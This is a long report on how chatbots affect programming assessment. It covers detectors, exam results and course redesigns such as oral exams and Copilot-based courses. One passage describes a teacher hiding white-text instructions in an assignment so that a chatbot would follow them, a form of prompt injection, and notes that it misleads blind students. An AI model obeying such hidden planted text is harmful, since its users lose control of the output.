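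The changes can also harm students who do the work themselves. Hou and colleagues suggest that cluttered images might confuse models, but warn that the images might also confuse students. Beginners can lose marks under strict rules about names and punctuation even if their programs otherwise work. Salim and colleagues left it to teachers to keep altered instructions clear. Their experiment can't show how often the alterations would mislead a beginner, because all the participants had already taken the courses and were using ChatGPT.

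Hidden text is a problem for blind students who use screen readers, which read a page aloud. One of the teachers in *Prompting the Professoriate* added instructions in white letters to an assignment, so that a chatbot would follow them but students would not see them. The University of Nebraska–Lincoln's teaching guide, *AI-Resistant Pedagogy*, points out that a student using a screen reader will hear those instructions as part of the assignment. A screen reader might also skip the letters that Salim and colleagues replaced with images. It works from the same underlying text that other students paste into a chatbot, so a teacher cannot easily mislead the chatbot without also misleading blind students.

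## What does a mark for unsupervised work still show?

Teachers cannot observe programming skill directly, so they mark the programs students hand in. A working program used to be good evidence of skill, because a student without the skill could rarely produce one alone. A chatbot can now produce one in seconds from the pasted instructions. Students who can program and students who can't may hand in equally good work, so teachers can no longer tell them apart by the mark alone. Michael Kölling of King's College London made this argument in 2023, when Prather and colleagues interviewed 22 computing teachers. He said teachers had used written work, whether text or programs, as a proxy for intellectual achievement, but that it was "no longer evidence of intellectual work having happened".

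Suppose that 90% of the students who can program pass an assignment, and that only 30% of the others pass without a model. A pass then triples the odds that a student can program. If the others start using a model and 90% of them pass too, a pass no longer changes the odds. A low mark may even suggest honesty, if it goes mainly to students who struggle and still hand in their own work.

The effect on a final grade depends on how much unsupervised work counts. In the Practical Programming course, projects carried about 80% of the grade and GPT-4 earned 83.4% on them. A student who handed in GPT-4's projects and scored zero on every test would get 0.8 × 83.4, or about 67%. That would pass where the pass mark is 50%, but this course required 75%. If a newer model earned full marks on the projects, the same student would get 80% in every unit and meet that requirement.

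Igor Chirikov of the University of California, Berkeley, studied grades given at a large Texas university from 2018 to 2025. In courses where AI could do much of the assessed work, the share of A grades rose by 13 percentage points from its 2022 level, according to Times Higher Education's *Grade inflation much higher in ‘AI-exposed’ degrees*. The Decoder's *AI is inflating student grades* reports that homework grades, not exam scores, drove the increase.

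A more direct check is to compare the same students' scores with and without supervision. *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* (Topaz and Bahl, 2026) cites two analyses in which the correlation between these scores was about 0.6 before chatbots. The paper examines an economics course at Brown University, where 59 students averaged 95.7 on a take-home midterm in spring 2026 and 48.8 on a supervised final. The correlation was only 0.06, so midterm scores barely predicted final scores. Topaz and Bahl point out that a final on largely different material could have the same effect, and that the scores can't show which students used AI, if any did.

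*Explain Your Code* (Sarne, Sagi and Ben Zion, 2026) describes a study in which an AI system questioned 247 students about programs they had written, with AI allowed, for an operating systems course at Bar-Ilan University in Israel. Most of the automated test results were so close to the maximum that the scores barely distinguished one student from another. A separate score for code quality had almost no correlation (−0.07) with how well the students explained the same code. The explanation score did correlate with their average grade across the degree (0.42). An AI system gave both the quality and the explanation scores, and nobody compared them with human marking. There are also no figures from before chatbots, so code quality may never have been a good guide to understanding in this course.

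### Students could copy before chatbots

One reply to Kölling's argument is that homework marks were never very reliable. Students could already copy from friends or pay for answers on sites such as Chegg. Sarne and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which about a third of introductory students whose programs passed the tests struggled to explain their own code. Frank Vahid of the University of California, Riverside, one of the teachers interviewed in 2023, compared the older kinds of help to a leaky roof and language models to the storm that floods the house.

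In *Plagiarism in the Age of Generative AI*, Chen, Lewis and colleagues (2024) studied a Python course for non-technical majors at a large US university. They compared 550 students from fall 2022 with 433 from spring 2023, the first full semester after ChatGPT's release, looking for code features that the course neither taught nor required, such as comments, extra test code and advanced syntax. For example, students had learned to subtract `x` from every number in a list with a loop, so the one-line answer `return [n - x for n in nums]` counted as suspicious.

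Suspicious answers became only modestly more common in spring 2023, but they had more comments and less test code, so they looked more like ChatGPT's answers and less like those on Chegg and similar sites. Many of the students who copied had probably just switched from those sites to ChatGPT.

This reply changes the argument to one about how much chatbots weaken a homework mark, which was already imperfect evidence of skill. A chatbot weakens it further because it is free, answers at once and involves no other person. The reply doesn't restore the mark's value, because a second way to get a program without being able to write it can only make the program weaker evidence.

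### Using a model as a skill

Some of the students surveyed by Prather and colleagues argued that a mark for work done with a model measures something useful, because programmers now work with these tools. *Integrating Large Language Models and Evaluating Student Outcomes* (2025) describes a CS1 course designed around using them.

This changes what the mark is supposed to show. Who wrote each line may not matter in a course that aims to teach students to build a working website, but it does in one that aims to teach them to write a loop. One instructor in the survey compared this to a hardware course, where a student who has to build a computer can't hand in one bought from a shop.

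A short exercise is a poor test of skill with AI. If pasting in the question is enough to get a correct program, nearly everyone will get full marks, and the mark won't separate skilled users from unskilled ones. Larger projects test this skill better, because students have to divide up the work, test the result and describe what is wrong.

### Why similarity checkers miss model-written code

Teachers have long used software such as MOSS and JPlag to find copied programs. JPlag reduces each program to a sequence of structural elements, such as the start of a loop or an assignment to a variable, and ignores the names. It then looks for long stretches that two programs share. A student who copies a classmate's work and renames the variables still gets a high similarity score.

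A student who uses a chatbot hasn't copied from anyone in the class, so comparing submissions may not reveal a match. Even two students who paste in the same question can get quite different programs, because a model's output varies from run to run.

Sağlam and Schmid (2025), in *Evaluating Software Plagiarism Detection in the Age of AI*, had GPT-4 write programs for three university assignments and compared every pair with the plagiarism detector JPlag. The median similarity was between 20% and 33%, depending on the assignment, compared with 0% to 6% for programs written independently by students. An added step that joins nearby matches raised the medians for GPT-4's programs to between 29% and 43%. Programs from the same model therefore resemble each other, but much less than a copy resembles its original. Comparing submissions this way could help a teacher find a group of students who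 used the same model, but not a student who was alone in using it.

*The Clash of Codes* (Zuzarte-Reis, Tajdini and Verano Merino, 2026) used the plagiarism detector JPlag to check submissions from an introductory Python course at a Dutch university, which set the same three assignments in 2022 and 2024. On the second assignment, 61.4% of the 2022 submissions had a perfect match with another student's, compared with 1.3% in 2024. The researchers suggest that students had moved from copying each other to using AI, but they had no direct record of AI use. If they are right, a teacher who relied on JPlag might have wrongly concluded that cheating had almost disappeared. The 2024 submissions for that assignment had a median similarity of only 19% to solutions from ChatGPT and Gemini. This is weak evidence for or against AI use, since the students' own prompts could have produced different programs.

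About half of the submissions for the first assignment had a perfect match in both years, probably because such a simple task has few sensible solutions. Even a perfect match is therefore poor evidence of copying on the shortest CS1 exercises.

### Detectors of AI-written code

AI-code detectors look for signs that a model wrote a particular program, instead of comparing submissions. Detectors made for prose do badly on code. Racovan, May and colleagues (2026), in *Argus*, cite a 2024 test in which such detectors' accuracy was close to 50%, about what guessing would achieve on an even mix of human and AI code.

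Specialized detectors have done much better. Zuzarte-Reis and colleagues cite one, MageCode, that reached up to 98.5% accuracy and wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of human programs. A 2026 detector trained on one course's assignments also did very well, but Racovan and colleagues note that it may not transfer to other universities or to models it was not trained on.

Even a 1% false-alarm rate matters when a course sets many assignments. If 300 honest students each submit 13 assignments, a detector with that rate will wrongly flag about 39 submissions. If the errors are independent, each student has a 12% chance (1 − 0.99¹³) of being wrongly flagged at least once.

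The average false-alarm rate can also hide large differences. *From Tokens to Files* (2026) reports that its detector's false-alarm rate varied by programming language and was, at worst, about ten times the overall rate. The detector was also wrong much more often when it highlighted particular lines or blocks as AI-written than when it judged a whole file. A highlighted line is therefore less reliable evidence than a whole-file result, though a teacher might find it more convincing.

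In a C course at Purdue University, Racovan and colleagues used their tool, Argus, to examine how students' programs developed as well as the finished code. Students work on a university server that saves a copy of their program whenever they test it. Argus looks for C features the course has not taught, unusually fast completion, and bursts of at least 30 new lines at 15 or more lines a minute, which suggest pasting. It ranks students by their total score, and staff then examine each case.

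In spring 2026, staff found strong evidence of AI use for 267 of 584 students (45.7%). In the same course, MOSS found only two or three suspicious cases per assignment. Argus scores had been close to zero in 2020 and 2022, before ChatGPT, which suggests that the tool rarely flags students' own work, though it sometimes does. Among the 150 students with the highest scores in 2026, staff found the evidence too weak for four. Some of the bursts of text, for example, were copied from the assignment description. Nobody knows how many of the 267 decisions were wrong, because there was no independent record of who had used AI.

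Chen, Lewis and colleagues used simple features, which are less reliable. They estimate that about 10% of the answers they flagged were the student's own work, and that they missed about 15% of copied answers. They warn against using such features to judge individual students.

### Student use and exam results

In surveys cited by Sarne and colleagues, 88% of UK undergraduates across all subjects said in 2025 that they used AI to help with assessments, and 94% said so in 2026. These figures include students who only ask for explanations, so they don't show how many hand in a model's work as their own.

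*Patterns of Learner–AI Interaction and Academic Performance in an Object-Oriented Programming Course* (Lepp, 2026) reports a survey of what students in the Tartu Java course used AI for. The course allowed AI for homework but not in the tests or the exam. Of the 210 students who answered in spring 2025, 87.1% had used AI at least once. They used it more often to find errors or get explanations than to write code.

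Lepp sorted the students into five groups by their reported use and compared their average scores:

| Reported AI use | Students | Test 1 (of 16) | Test 2 (of 16) | Exam (of 33) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | 14.78 | 13.11 | 26.59 |
| Low | 50 | 14.77 | 12.16 | 24.70 |
| Moderate | 64 | 15.10 | 12.53 | 25.82 |
| High, but little code writing | 32 | 14.57 | 12.48 | 25.25 |
| Very high for all purposes | 37 | 14.90 | 11.12 | 25.41 |

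None of the differences between groups was statistically significant. Students who used AI mainly for explanations and debugging, which many teachers recommend, did no better than the rest. Across all students, more frequent AI use was weakly correlated with lower scores, with coefficients between −0.12 and −0.19.

The groups were too small to rule out a real difference. On the second test, students who never used AI scored two points higher than the heaviest users, with a margin of error of about 2.4 points. The true gap could be anywhere from zero to more than four points out of 16.

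The link was much stronger at Purdue, where staff flagged students whose code showed signs that a model had written it. The flagged students averaged 61.9% on three supervised exams, compared with 73.5% for the others. Students flagged on one assignment averaged 69.4%, and those flagged on five averaged 59.0%. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because Lepp counted any use that students reported, even requests for explanations.

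### Why a correlation cannot settle the cause

Students who let a model do their homework may learn less and then do worse in the exam. Students who are already struggling may also turn to a model more often, and students with little time or interest may both use a model and study less. Each of these would produce a negative correlation between model use and exam results. In Lepp's survey, the heaviest users found the homework harder and rated their understanding lower than non-users did, which fits the first two explanations.

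A weak correlation doesn't show that AI has no effect, either. Lepp suggests it may have helped struggling students keep up. If so, they would have scored lower without it, a benefit that can't be seen in the similar group averages.

Chen, Lewis and colleagues partly dealt with this problem by comparing students with the same score on the first supervised exam. A student with suspicious features in 10% of later homework answers scored about 4.7 points lower on the final exam in fall 2022, and 3.6 points lower in spring 2023. The difference between the semesters was not statistically significant, so copying from ChatGPT was not clearly worse than copying from Chegg. The comparison can't account for any differences in motivation or free time between students with the same first exam score.

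Experiments that randomly assign access to AI can test whether it affects learning. Sarne and colleagues cite one in which developers learned an unfamiliar Python library. Those with AI help understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code. But *ChatGPT in Introductory Programming* (2025) found that access to ChatGPT did not lower students' scores on questions about programming concepts. Two groups took turns using it. Their scores did not differ significantly after the first assignment, and the group with ChatGPT did slightly better after the second.

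The way students use the tool may explain some of this disagreement. Chen and Jiang (2025), in *Examining the Usage of Generative AI Models in Student Learning Activities*, observed 24 undergraduates as they solved programming tasks with ChatGPT. Students who had it write complete solutions did better on the tasks, especially if they were beginners, but did not consistently learn more. Those who relied on it heavily and those who barely used it both learned less than students who used it moderately. The experiment is too small to show how much a whole term of either habit would change an exam mark.

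## How have courses changed what they assess?

Many teachers changed their courses before there was good evidence about how chatbots affect learning. In 2023, Prather and colleagues chose 22 teachers to interview because they already had concrete plans or views about change, so the interviews show what some teachers were trying but not how common it was. One had cut programming assignments from 50% of the course grade to nothing and added "coding interviews", which students take without a model. Jean Mehta of Saint Xavier University planned to give each student an oral exam of 20 to 30 minutes at the end of every section of the course. Others gave more weight to supervised exams or marked how students worked, using diaries, presentations and work submitted in stages.

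Teachers who cut the marks for homework could still assign it. One told students that the assignments were mainly for practice, that a program did not have to be fully correct to earn credit, and that the quizzes and the exam would measure what they had learned. Mark Liffiton of Illinois Wesleyan University said he cut the marks for fairness, because giving homework a large share would reward students who had a tool do it.

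### What became common

The ACM, a computing association, surveyed teachers between May and October 2025. The *ACM Task Force on Generative AI and Programming Assessment Final Report* (Gordon, Denny and colleagues, 2026) found that 68% of the 459 teachers who answered the question had changed their assessment because of AI, and 276 described how. *Four Years of GenAI* (Mahmoud, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 56 teachers in 17 countries and found that 78% had modified their assessments.

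| Change | Described by teachers in the ACM survey (of 276) | Share of teachers in the smaller survey |
|---|---|---|
| More supervised exams or in-class work | 56 (20%) | 66% |
| Less weight on take-home work | 38 (14%) | about 50% (any change of weights) |
| Oral exams or interviews | 36 (13%) | 84% |
| Exams or assignments on paper | 35 (13%) | not listed |
| More marks for process | 19 (7%) | 42% |

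The percentages differ so much partly because the researchers asked in different ways. Teachers in the ACM survey answered in their own words and could easily leave something out, while Mahmoud and colleagues gave their respondents a list of formats. The list covered changes teachers had made or were considering. More teachers reported an increase in oral exams (84%) than said they had modified their assessments at all, so the 84% may include some who were only planning one.

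Neither survey used a random sample, and both cover more than CS1. Only 30% of the teachers in the smaller survey taught introductory programming. Both also measure change, which can understate how common an assessment format is. Some teachers had changed nothing because they already relied on supervised, closed-book exams.

### Supervised exams on a computer

In these exams, students write and run programs in a supervised room, often with the internet blocked, and an autograder marks the results. The exam measures whether a student can solve short problems alone within a time limit. Homework used to measure much the same skill, but in an exam the teacher can be more confident about who wrote the program.

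Computer-based exams take little staff time to mark, so most of their cost is in rooms, computers and supervision. Leo Porter of the University of California San Diego told Prather and colleagues that it was hard to find and organize enough testing facilities. Paper exams avoid this problem, but people have to mark them and students can't run their code. One teacher in the ACM survey called writing code on paper just to keep AI out "complete nonsense".

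About 70 computing teachers compared methods at an online workshop in July 2026, which Akbar, Challen and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI Can Do Your Homework. Now What?* One had students bring laptops to the exam room and type their answers so software could mark them. Another used a testing center where students chose their own times for four 50-minute exams. Scores there had dropped five points between semesters, and the teacher suspected students were now using AI to do the assignments. The workshop gathered teachers' own accounts and took no measurements.

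The main argument for supervision is the gap that can appear between supervised and unsupervised marks, as in the Brown University economics course. But a short exam can't test whether a student can design a larger program or work in a team.

### Oral exams and code reviews

In an oral exam or code review, a student answers questions about a program, usually one they have submitted. For `count_passes`, the examiner might ask what the function returns for an empty list, then ask the student to change it so that the caller can choose the pass mark. The question tests whether the student can read the code, and the change requires them to write some on the spot.

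Teachers at the workshop recommended asking students to extend or change the code during the exam, because students can rehearse an explanation. They had seen students do well by carefully studying code from a model, without being able to write it themselves.

One teacher reported that students who had written their own programs could find the relevant part and answer within half a minute. The others were still searching their submissions for an answer to the first question when their ten minutes ran out. In a data structures course, examiners used a five-point scale, giving five for working through a problem without prompting and one for getting through it with a lot of help from teammates.

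Oral exams take far more staff time than autograded work. At 20 to 30 minutes per student, one round takes 10 to 15 hours for a class of 30 and 100 to 150 hours for a class of 300. *The Conversational Exam* (2026) reports that even a class of close to 60 was too large for individual oral exams, and describes an alternative format designed for that reason.

Some courses share the work among many examiners. Before chatbots, a software engineering course with 200 students interviewed every member of each project team. Its 10 to 15 teaching assistants sat in on the first round together to agree on standards, then each took three or four teams. Another course examines only some of its students each week and doesn't tell them in advance whose turn it is.

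Oral exams are harder to mark consistently when there are more examiners. Teachers interviewed for *Barriers that Programming Instructors Face While Performing Emergency Pedagogical Design* (2025) doubted whether their teaching assistants marked these exams alike, but reported no formal checks. Oral exams can also disadvantage students who have trouble communicating, because a poor explanation may reflect weak understanding, weak speaking skills or both.

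*Allowing Generative AI in CS1 with Code Review Interviews* (Fowles, 2026) describes an introductory programming course at Utah State University in which students may use AI on assignments, and trained teaching assistants question them about their code every week. At ten minutes per student, these reviews would take 50 hours a week for a class of 300.

Fowles compared fall 2024 with fall 2025 and found that students still showed adequate understanding in written exams, although they used AI more for their assignments. Students were very positive about the reviews, and most complaints were about scheduling or poorly trained assistants. The results can't show how much the reviews contributed on their own, because the course also used a flipped classroom, in which students study the material before class and practice in class.

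A written quiz about the homework is a quicker way to check understanding, because the whole class can take it at once. *Ensuring Computer Science Learning in the AI Era* (2026) describes a course that allowed AI on assignments and then gave quizzes based on them. Students' feedback was generally positive, but a survey of opinions doesn't measure how much they learned.

### A course with ChatGPT assignments and recorded explanations

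Recorded explanations are easier to schedule than live exams. *Fostering Comprehension in Introductory Programming through Code Reviews and Verbal Explanations* (Dillon, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) describes a fall 2024 introductory Java course with 32 students that combined recorded explanations with assignments that required ChatGPT.

The first assignment was ordinary. For the second, students planned a solution, had ChatGPT write the program, analyzed the code in writing, and compared it with their plan. Each of the four parts was worth up to 25 points.

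The third assignment also required students to program. They wrote out the steps in ordinary language, turned them into Java, and only then had ChatGPT produce an alternative. They recorded themselves thinking aloud as they reviewed both programs, then wrote a comparison of the two. Their own program was worth 30 of the 100 points, ChatGPT's program 15 and the recording 10.

For the final project, students chose their own problem and recorded a line-by-line explanation of their program. The recording counted for 30% of the project mark, and the report and the program made up the rest.

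Half the class got full marks on each of the two ChatGPT assignments, and the averages were 84.8 and 82.5. Some students lost marks for incomplete work, including some who made no recording. In the final project, every student explained their program clearly, and students lost marks only when the program didn't do what it was supposed to do.

A student can have a model write the script for a recorded walkthrough and then read it aloud, so Dillon and colleagues go too far when they conclude that students can't fake understanding in this format. A teacher at the July 2026 workshop had seen students use AI to write scripts for video assignments. A recording also leaves no chance for the follow-up questions that make a live exam hard to rehearse.

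The course had no control group, so its scores can't show whether students understood more than they would have with ordinary assignments. The project and the two assignments also had different tasks and marking schemes, so the better explanations at the end aren't clear evidence of improvement. Only 16 students answered the survey questions about ChatGPT. On a seven-point scale, they gave it an average of 5.8 for helping them learn to program and 4.9 for critical thinking.

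### Marking the development history

Teachers can also look at how a program developed. Version control software keeps successive versions of a student's files, and some courses log every keystroke. These records show whether the program grew through small additions and corrections or appeared all at once. Some teachers at the workshop set very small milestones so that a large, sudden change would stand out.

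Staff at Purdue used saved versions like these to look for misconduct. Teachers who grade process use them to assess how well a student plans, tests and revises. One workshop participant proposed that students submit three things: the program, a log of their conversations with AI that shows their own contribution, and a video reflection.

Software can collect the history, but someone still has to read it. Porter expected open-ended assignments to take much longer to grade, because staff would have to look at the code or watch videos of it running.

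The evidence for this method is the weakest of the four, because a model can produce the history too. It can write a convincing reflection, and a student can add a model's program to the record a few lines at a time. Students may also leave out some of their AI use, and one teacher found that many declared none to avoid writing the details. Participants in the workshop's discussion of fairness generally thought these records could help students reflect on their work, but did not consider them reliable evidence for a grade.

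### Having a model mark explanations

Explain-in-plain-English questions, which test whether students can read code, are slow to mark by hand. In the course that Smith and Zilles studied, at least two teaching assistants typically marked each answer and settled any disagreement.

Smith and Zilles tried an alternative in which a model writes a program from the student's explanation, and that program is then tested. For example, a student shown `count_passes` in an exam might write that it "counts the marks above 50".

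1. Software inserts the explanation into a prompt that tells GPT-4 to write a function called `studentCode` that does this. GPT-4 sees the explanation but not the original code.
2. GPT-4 writes a function that counts marks with `>` instead of `>=`.
3. The software runs this function on the teacher's test cases. For `[50, 49, 80]` it returns 1 instead of 2.
4. Because one test failed, the student gets no marks. The software can show the student the generated function and the failed test.

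An explanation that says "50 or more" would pass, and so would a correct line-by-line account. The human graders were stricter than the method on line-by-line accounts.

Because a model's output can vary, Smith and Zilles tried three versions of the method. One used a single program generated at a temperature of 0. The other two used five programs generated at a temperature of 0.5, with one version requiring three to pass and the other requiring one. Agreement with human graders was almost the same for all three versions, so random variation in GPT-4's programs was not the main problem.

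The method was also sometimes too strict. On a few questions about strings, it rejected many answers that the graders had accepted. These answers referred to variables in code that the students had been shown but GPT-4 had not.

The method mainly saves staff time. A teacher only has to write test cases, as for a code-writing exercise, whereas earlier automatic markers for explanations needed many hand-marked answers to each new question. The method suits practice, where leniency does little harm and immediate feedback is useful. For an exam, a teacher who cares whether students explain the code's purpose or just list its steps would still need a person or a second check. Students would also need supervision, because a chatbot can write the explanation as easily as the program.

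### A CS1 course built around GitHub Copilot

Explaining code is central to the ten-week course described in *Integrating Large Language Models and Evaluating Student Outcomes*. Students at a large US research university used GitHub Copilot from the first week. They still learned variables, conditionals, loops and functions, but spent more time than usual on breaking down problems, writing prompts, testing and debugging. They also did three large projects on topics they chose, with Copilot's help.

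The projects counted for only 10% of the grade, and homework for 15%. Four exams during the term made up 30% and the final exam 25%. The final had three supervised parts:

| Part | Time | Share of the final |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly multiple-choice questions on reading, testing and debugging code | 90 minutes | 70% |
| Four programs written without GitHub Copilot | 45 minutes | 15% |
| One larger program written with GitHub Copilot | 45 minutes | 15% |

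On the final exam, writing code alone counted for less than 4% of the course grade, although the earlier exams also included some small coding tasks.

Supervised exams with AI were hard to run. *Evaluating CS1-LLM* (Vadaparty, Smith and colleagues, 2026), the later published version of the paper, reports that the teachers had planned to include GitHub Copilot in three of the term's four exams. On the second exam, logging in took too long because students needed their phones to confirm their identity and some had forgotten their passwords, so the teachers dropped Copilot from the next two.

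The final exam included seven questions from an earlier international study of CS1 courses, to check whether students had still learned the basics. Students had to work out what code does in five questions and identify or describe the result or purpose of a loop in the other two. They did about as well as the international average from before chatbots on six questions, and 11% better on the seventh, which required a short explanation in plain English.

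Vadaparty and colleagues suggest that writing prompts and judging the results may have helped students describe code. This is plausible, but students also practiced explain-in-plain-English questions in their homework, which could have had the same effect without any AI.

The comparison has no control group, such as students at the same university who took an ordinary CS1 course in the same term. A score close to the international average could therefore mean that students learned less than usual, if students there normally beat that average, or more than usual, if they normally fall below it.

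The marking of the explanation question adds to the uncertainty. Graders gave four points for a clear statement of purpose, three for a less abstract one and two for a line-by-line account. A lead of 11% is less than half a point on this scale, so slightly more generous marking could explain much of it. The result is also based on 250 students instead of 535, because an error in the question made the first group's answers unusable.

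None of the seven questions required students to write a program. The results are some evidence that students can learn to read code in a course like this, but they don't show whether the students could write it as well as earlier classes. About a quarter of those who answered the surveys felt they relied too much on GitHub Copilot. Some thought it unfair to use Copilot throughout the course but not be allowed to use it in most exams.

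The researchers also found gaps between demographic groups in exam scores but not in project grades, and concluded that projects reduce such gaps. But they noted that most students' project grades were probably close to the maximum. Grades that high can hide differences in skill between any two groups.

### Should students still learn to write code from scratch?

Teachers disagree about assessment partly because they disagree about what CS1 should teach. Most on both sides want students to understand code. They disagree about how much code students have to write themselves to reach that understanding, and whether writing code is still worth teaching for its own sake.

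Teachers who keep writing code as the main goal argue that it builds the knowledge needed for everything else. Dan Garcia of the University of California, Berkeley, told Prather and colleagues that schools still teach long division despite calculators, and don't let children use calculators while they learn it. Liffiton wanted students to practice tasks the tools can do to prepare for work that is beyond the tools. Michael Caspersen of Aarhus University expected a good programmer with a language model to be worth two good programmers, but a mediocre programmer to add nothing to what the model can do alone.

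Some classroom experience supports them. In a high school course in Austria, Christian Tomaschitz had half the class learn with ChatGPT and half with an electronic textbook. The ChatGPT group solved problems faster but seemed to understand less. Another teacher planned to introduce GitHub Copilot in a class of 450 but abandoned the idea after 150 students got a zero, according to *Barriers that Programming Instructors Face While Performing Emergency Pedagogical Design*. These are individual teachers' observations, and neither shows that students must write every program from scratch.

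Other teachers argue that CS1 has long neglected skills other than writing programs. Prather and colleagues cite a collection of 234 course descriptions from 2019 in which writing programs was one of the five most common learning goals, while tracing what a program does appeared in only 3%. Porter said that his course had always expected students to break problems into parts but had never taught them how. If a model writes the first version, students need to specify what they want, test the result and find its faults. Briana Morrison of the University of Virginia described an exercise in which students get a problem, a prompt and a model's wrong answer, and must explain the error.

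Many teachers now rate these skills above writing code. In the survey by Mahmoud and colleagues, 93% considered critically evaluating AI output very or extremely important for computing students, compared with 39% for code development. Most respondents taught more advanced students, who can usually write simple programs already, so their priorities may not apply to CS1.

The strongest reason to keep assessing some code writing is that the ability to read code may depend on it. Most teachers in one workshop discussion doubted that a student who can't write code could criticize it well. One participant observed that expert programmers who say they no longer write code still step in to make specific technical decisions, such as which library to use. Others replied that current models can test the candidate libraries and choose between them in minutes.

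That reply also weakens the case for reading code. One workshop participant had designed a course on reading code because she expected students to write less of it. Six months later, she doubted that they would need to read it either. She had just spent a week having one model write code and another review it, with no person looking at it.

Teachers can't rely fully on their own experience to decide how much code beginners should write, because they learned to program before AI tools existed and can't know which of their early struggles were necessary. Vadaparty and colleagues give less weight to writing code but keep it as a goal. Their students may need it in later courses that don't allow AI, and nobody yet knows how important it is for learning to program. Researchers could test this fairly by randomly assigning beginners to practice mostly writing or mostly reading code, then having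 both groups find faults in unfamiliar programs under supervision.
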